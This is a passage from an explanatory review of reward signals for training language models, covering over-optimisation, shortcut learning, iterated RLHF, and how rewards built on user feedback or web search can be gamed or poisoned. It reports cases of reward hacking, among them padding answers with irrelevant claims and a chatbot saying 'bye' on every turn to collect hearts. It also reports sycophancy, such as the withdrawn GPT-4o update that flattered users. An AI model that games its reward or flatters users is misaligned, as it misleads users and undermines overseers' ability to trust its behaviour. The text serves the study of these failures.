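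Training can make scorers more sensitive to changes in the rules or in the behavior they judge. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained models on examples that changed the rules but not the AI agent's actions, changed the actions but not the rules, or reordered the rules without changing the correct verdict. Its 4-billion-parameter model was right 89.3% of the time on new examples of this kind, while two models trained on fixed categories of harm scored about 59%. But on DynaBench, a test from another team, it scored 71.8%, behind DynaGuard-8B at 80.1%. Some of its advantage therefore seems specific to the kind of example it was trained on.

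Edits can also have unintended effects. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording criteria without changing their purpose shifted a judge's preferences by up to 27.9%, and the shift carried over into models trained with that judge. Its own experiments showed that when a language model revises a rubric without checking it against labelled examples, the rubric drifts towards that model's own standards. The paper proposes testing each revision against labelled examples before accepting it.

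For the drug guideline, those examples should include answers whose verdicts ought to change, answers about patients who can't take B, and answers about unrelated drugs. Labels can also help developers choose principles. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that a model's scoring barely improved when it used principles it had written itself, but improved significantly when only the principles that led to correct verdicts were kept. Selecting with the correct answers accounts for some of that gain, but the result still suggests that developers shouldn't assume a plausible rule will work.

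### Retraining the policy and what it costs

Most of these experiments measure only the scorer's judgments. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) also measured whether changing the written criteria changes the trained policy. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in the experiments. A language model scored each answer on every criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of those scores.

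The team then changed some of the weights, picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt under the new reward, and fine-tuned the model on those answers. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones made all three models' answers more conservative, even on political topics that weren't in the training data. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful. The experiment is good evidence that developers can steer a policy through explicit criteria, but it didn't test what happens when the text of a criterion changes.

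Yu and colleagues began by writing one principle that asked for refusals of harmful requests, fewer refusals of safe ones, and a gentle tone with alternatives when refusing. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts with GRPO, using RewardAnything as the only source of reward and no new preference labels. The trained model refused slightly fewer safe requests, still refused most unsafe ones, and offered alternatives more often. A developer could follow the same procedure after a rule change, although this experiment changed the model's manner rather than reversing advice it had already learned.

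Old habits may be hard to change if they come from an earlier training stage. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning largely set the positions models take on contested topics. Later preference training with PPO, DPO or SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model, changed those positions very little. The study used two general preference datasets, so it doesn't show that targeted preference pairs would fail. But it suggests that developers should check both the supervised fine-tuning data and the preference pairs for recommendations of drug A.

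The amount of data and compute needed for retraining varies widely. A small adjustment may need only a couple of thousand prompts, while *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of at least 70,000 GPU hours to repeat a long training run for reasoning on a model with just 1.5 billion parameters. That would take about three days on 1,000 GPUs. Updating a model after one guideline changes shouldn't require repeating such a run, but developers would still have to check that the update hadn't made the model worse in other ways.

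Scorers that read rules are easy to update but take a lot of compute to run, because they reason about the rules for every answer. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total compute for safety reasoning. It reduces this load by using small classifiers to decide which content needs the slower check. A conventional reward model takes less compute to run but is harder to update, so written rules are most attractive when the rules change often or examples are scarce. Neither kind of scorer suits a fact that changes every day, such as a drug's price, which the policy should look up when a user asks.

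## Reward gaming, unreliable sources and other effects on alignment

An up-to-date reward can still train a model badly, because any reward is a stand-in for what developers want. A policy can sometimes raise its score without getting better at what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward gaming or reward hacking. For example, the policy that Chen and colleagues trained on VeriScore raised its score by padding its answers with true but irrelevant claims.

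In *over-optimisation*, gaming makes the measured reward keep rising during training while true quality levels off and then falls. Lambert also describes a milder form, in which no measurement shows any gaming but the model becomes wordy, rigid or sycophantic (too ready to agree with and flatter the user).

### Training too hard against a reward model

Tracking true quality through a whole training run would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those pairs. They then optimised answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed. To optimise, they used either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers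 and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α reflects how fast true quality improves at first, and β (a different β from the one in DPO) reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. If α were 1 and β 0.25, best-of-n would peak at a gold score of 1.0 with about 150 answers and fall to 0.75 with 22,000. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

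One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer the proxy picked as the number of candidates grew.

| Candidates | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Scores on single questions are much noisier than the averages, which is why the gold score recovers in the last row. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge in that row, which is questionable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and its labels, not the gap between the labels and what people really want.

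They suggest two main reasons for the shape of the curve. The first is that part of any high proxy score is noise. If noise and true quality vary equally, only half of a gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality. Simple noise of this kind can only slow the improvement, so they attribute the fall mostly to the second reason, distribution shift. For example, a proxy that learned from ordinary answers that longer is better will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

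Larger proxies and more labels reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve but didn't raise the curve. The team warns that this result may depend on their settings.

How much do more labels help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain in true reward:

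gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence that the developers allow, σ the spread of true rewards among answers, and p the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. When p is 1, increasing M from a thousand to a million raises the limit imposed by the labels only about 38%. The formula also suggests stopping optimisation at a K of about log(pM), because going further gains nothing more from the labels and risks over-optimisation.

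The team tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score grew about as slowly as the formula predicts. With the smallest proxy, the team couldn't tell from the data whether the score grew with √(log M) or log M, but both are far slower than growth with M or √M. The agreement is a little surprising, because the derivation assumes that a label on one answer carries no information about any other answer, which isn't true of a real reward model. The experiments used simulated labels and only selected or reweighted existing answers, without training a policy.

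### Removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO can suffer from over-optimisation even though it has no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third offline method called SLiC, each with seven strengths of the constraint β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

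With all three methods, win rates rose as the policy moved away from the reference model, then fell. When the constraint was loose, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost at once, while the largest held up better, especially with IPO. Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, though a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence fitted about as well as Gao's formula.

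Developers can't use the usual training metrics to find where the win rate peaks. For DPO, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was closely related to the win rate. Penalising length didn't prevent the decline after the peak, so the policies were evidently exploiting more than length.

This happens partly because stored pairs don't fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, judges split evenly between A and B, nobody has compared C with anything, and the reference model gives all three the same probability. A policy that gives A and B 50% each minimises the DPO loss, but so does one that gives A and B equally tiny probabilities and C nearly all the rest. A separate reward model also lacks comparisons involving C, and may well overrate it. But in DPO the undetermined probabilities are the policy's own, so no later step scores C before the policy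 starts producing it.

DPO's built-in restraint also weakens as training goes on. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show that part of the DPO loss acts like a KL penalty, but only while the answers in the data resemble what the policy now writes. Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by

weight = π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) × π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)

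with a cap to keep extreme values from destabilising training. If both answers have become half as likely as they were under the reference model, the pair counts for a quarter as much. Nguyen and colleagues report less over-optimisation than with ordinary DPO, especially when β is low.

Reweighting gives no information about answer C, though, because no pair contains it. Even methods with mathematical guarantees depend on coverage. The bound in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) contains a factor that compares how often the best policy would give an answer with how often that answer appears in the data. If the best policy would give some answer 20% of the time and that answer makes up 1% of the data, the factor is at least 20.

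### Shortcuts that a scorer learns from its labels

Some reward gaming starts before the policy is involved. If the answers labellers prefer also tend to be longer or better formatted, a reward model can predict the labels from length and formatting. This is called shortcut learning, and Xiao and colleagues note that policies exploit such shortcuts whether the reward is explicit or implicit.

A long answer isn't necessarily a bad training example, since it may be longer because it explains more. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, therefore test whether the reward model is relying on the surface. Simple rules rewrite the chosen answer with its content intact but with, say, plainer formatting or less padding. The method then measures how much the reward margin over the rejected answer changes, adds a penalty if the preference flips, and sets the pair's weight in the loss:

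weight = max( 0.1, 1 − sensitivity )

If the chosen answer leads by 0.8, but by only 0.5 after its bullet points are removed, the sensitivity is 0.3 and the pair keeps 70% of its weight. If removing them puts the rejected answer ahead, the weight drops towards the floor of 0.1.

The method recalculates the weight as the reward model learns, but it does not change the labels or add new ones. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench for a reward model based on Qwen3-4B.

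| When the sensitivity is measured | Hard pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Once, before training | 38.5% | 66.4% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 40.2% | 67.7% |
| Throughout training | 50.0% | 73.1% |

Fixed weights did worse than no weights. Before training, the reward model hasn't learned any shortcuts, so its sensitivities are mostly meaningless and can lead the method to discount good pairs. This is one of the clearest cases in which a dynamic calculation works better than a static one on the same labels.

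Even after the improvement, the 4-billion-parameter model does about as well as guessing on the hard pairs. The 8-billion-parameter model does only slightly better, rising from 49.8% to 54.4%. The results show that the scorer relies less on shortcuts, which should make it harder to game, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure gaming or train a policy against either model.

### Fresh labels help, up to a point

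The obvious way to close the gaps that a policy exploits in its reward model is to collect new judgements of the policy's latest answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how well this works over four rounds. In each round, a gold model labelled the current policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers retrained a small reward model and ran PPO against it.

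With one round of labels, the gold score collapsed to below zero after the KL divergence passed about 200. With four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence. It did so even when each new reward model used only the latest 1,000 labels, so the gain came at least partly from judging answers that were more relevant. Keeping all the old labels as well worked best.

Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every design, and most methods improved little after the third. Gao and colleagues had predicted similar diminishing returns. In their formula, splitting the same amount of training into k rounds adds β · d · log k to the gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Combining reward models from different rounds, an approach similar to that of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), worked less well than keeping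 the data from those rounds, although the gap was smaller with a larger reward model.

Starting each round from the original fine-tuned model worked best. When the team continued from the latest policy instead, flaws learned in an early round tended to persist, and a better reward model often couldn't correct them. A developer who updates the reward but keeps training the same policy may therefore benefit less than expected. The models were tiny, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 million in the main reward model, and larger ones may recover more easily.

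### When the fresh signal measures the wrong thing

In Wolf's experiment, the new labels were always correct because the gold model defined what was correct. Real users' reactions can be unreliable. In the best-known failure, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

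OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

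Adding a new signal can weaken the main one even if nobody lowers the main signal's weight. If the main signal has 70% of the total weight and developers add a new signal worth 30% of the old total, the main signal's share falls to 54%.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. But the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to do well on, so it could hardly have exposed the problem. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

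This is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of other changes, such as those to memory. A study at Meta gives cleaner evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart, and trained three versions of a Llama 3 70B model that differed only in the weight on that reward. Each version received at least a million prompts from real users.

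| Weight on the heart reward | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The policy therefore learned to say goodbye, sometimes on every turn while the user was still typing. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. About one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to roughly 280 extra hearts per million messages, while the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

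The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave, and training on it increased the number of hearts. But more hearts don't necessarily mean more helpful responses. The model also tended to give low scores to valid refusals, since few people send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request.

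Neither case shows that newer judgements are worse than older ones. Stored preferences can favour flattery too. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that researchers often can't tell whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or a combination makes a model more sycophantic. A live signal from users ties reward more closely to pleasing people and leaves less time for anyone to check the result. Scoring new answers with a frozen reward model may have a similar effect, and *CroCo* suggests this may have happened in its online run.

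### When the source is wrong

A reward that depends on web pages gives the people who write those pages some influence over training. Most false pages contain honest mistakes or outdated information. But a company could publish favourable reviews of its own product, and a political group could flood the web with one version of a disputed event. If the scorer treats these pages as accurate, the policy earns reward for repeating their claims.

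There is good evidence that scorers rely on what their tools return, since Themis's verdicts usually reversed when researchers reversed a tool's result. Under the binary reward that Chen and colleagues used, a single false page could also cancel out several accurate ones.

A false page does more lasting harm when it is used in training than when a model reads it to answer one question, because correcting the page doesn't correct a policy that has already learned from it. Counting sources gives little protection, since twenty pages may all have copied the same press release. Text written by language models adds another risk, because it can repeat a policy's own earlier mistakes and so seem to confirm them.

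Developers can restrict searches to trusted sources, or save the pages and inspect them before training. Both measures lose some of the coverage and freshness that make search useful. The tax authority's own site is enough to check a tax threshold, but there may be no equivalent site for a disputed news event. The Themis test didn't involve planted web pages or train a policy on the results, so it doesn't show how much manipulation it would take to change a trained model.

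### Whether grounded rewards make a model better aligned

There is a reasonable case that rewards grounded in fact checking improve alignment. A careful fact checker won't give an answer a higher score for sounding confident or charming, and a model that invents fewer facts is more honest in an important respect. Grounding can also catch some flattery. If a user wrongly insists that the tax threshold is still 12,000, agreeing is a factual error as well as a way of pleasing them, and a checker with the right page would mark it down.

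If a user asks whether their first novel is any good, there is nothing to look up. If someone who lost their savings in a risky fund asks whether they were stupid to invest, a search can establish that the fund had published warnings, but not whether the answer should open with that fact, how gently to put it, or whether the person mainly needs to hear what to do next. Refusals are harder still, because accurate instructions for something dangerous are worse than inaccurate ones, yet the judge that Findeis and colleagues tested sometimes preferred such instructions to a refusal.

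Values can also be written down, and a scorer can consult a company's published principles just as it consults an encyclopaedia. This is useful, but the principles record what somebody decided, so checking an answer against them shows only whether it complies. When two principles conflict, as candour and kindness often do, somebody still has to judge which matters more.

A stronger reply is that nobody proposes using fact checks alone. RewardAgent adds its checks to an ordinary preference score, and OpenAI's mixture includes correctness alongside safety and users' opinions. The preference score can cover tone, tact and refusals while the fact checks cover factual accuracy.

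That is probably the right design, but it depends on the weights, and these are hard to set. Take a reward equal to the preference score plus w times the fact score, and two prompts:

| Prompt | Answer | Preference score | Fact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User insists on the old tax threshold | Agrees | 0.9 | 0 |
| User insists on the old tax threshold | Corrects them | 0.4 | 1 |
| User asks for dangerous instructions | Gives accurate ones | 0.2 | 1 |
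| User asks for dangerous instructions | Refuses | 0.9 | 0 |

The correction wins only if the weight w is above 0.5, and the refusal wins only if w is below 0.7. If the preference model were slightly worse and scored the dangerous instructions at 0.5, the refusal would win only if w were below 0.4, so no single weight would work for both prompts.

Developers can avoid this by skipping the fact check where it doesn't belong, as RewardAgent's router does, but the router then has to detect those cases. They can also replace the sum with a condition. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is already high. Similarly, a system could reject any answer that contradicts a reliable source and use preferences to rank the rest. This avoids having to weigh charm against false claims, although someone still has to decide which sources are reliable and where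 to set the threshold. In practice, Han and colleagues tried several weights and compared the results, which worked reasonably well because they had other measures of quality to check them against.

So grounding is better seen as a remedy for one kind of error than as a general route to alignment. It gives a model an incentive to be accurate but none to be considerate, and a checker that scores "I don't know" as highly as a correct answer also gives it little incentive to be useful.

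### What an overseer can check, repeat and correct

Rewards will go wrong, so it matters how easily people can find and correct the errors, and this varies considerably between signals.

| Signal | Open to inspection | Repeatable | To correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved pairs with DPO | Every pair and label | The whole training run, apart from small random differences | Change the pairs and retrain the policy |
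| Frozen reward model | The pairs, and a score for any answer | The same, and the scores themselves | Retrain the reward model, then the policy |
| Users' reactions | A log of reactions, without reasons | Training on the log, but not the users' behaviour | Lower the weight or drop the signal, then retrain |
| Scorer with live search | Queries, pages and written verdicts, if someone saves them | Only the verdicts whose pages someone saved | Block or replace the source, then retrain |

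A large advantage of a saved dataset is that an auditor can search it for problems before any training takes place. Sharma and colleagues found the preference for agreeable answers that way. Meta's researchers could have counted how often "bye" earned a heart before they trained the policy, but only if they had known to look for it. Auditing is limited because a dataset has countless regularities, and reading the pairs doesn't show which ones the model will pick up. With DPO, what the model learns from the pairs is stored only in the policy's weights. A separate reward model lets an overseer change one feature of an answer and see whether the score moves, which is how DynaCF finds shortcuts. Anyone who has kept both the policy and the reference model can run the same test on DPO's implicit reward, but that reward is sensitive to exact wording, which makes the result harder to interpret.

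Nobody can repeat a live search exactly, because pages change and search engines reorder their results. Saving the retrieved pages allows an auditor to replay the verdicts on answers that the scorer has already judged. However, a new training run would soon produce answers with different claims, and the scorer would need pages that nobody had saved. Comparable runs therefore need a fixed collection of pages, like the one Chen and colleagues used.

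Search also lets an overseer trace some of a scorer's mistakes to their sources. If a scorer wrongly penalises an answer about the tax threshold, an overseer can open the log, see that it relied on a page from two years ago, and block that page. With an ordinary reward model, the overseer sees only a low score. The scorer's written explanation deserves less trust than the pages, since a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its score. Reversing the evidence, as the Themis team did, is a better test of what the score depends on.

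Users' reactions are the hardest signal to oversee. Han and colleagues observe that users, rather than researchers, define what the reward means. The team had to work out its effects by using a tone classifier and reading conversations, which they say doesn't scale.

Whichever reward signal causes a problem, the quickest fix is usually to go back to an earlier model. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the Sunday night after the release, which reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took only about a day because it still had the old weights. Finding out which reward had caused the problem took longer, and OpenAI still described its explanation as an early assessment in the account it published the following Friday.
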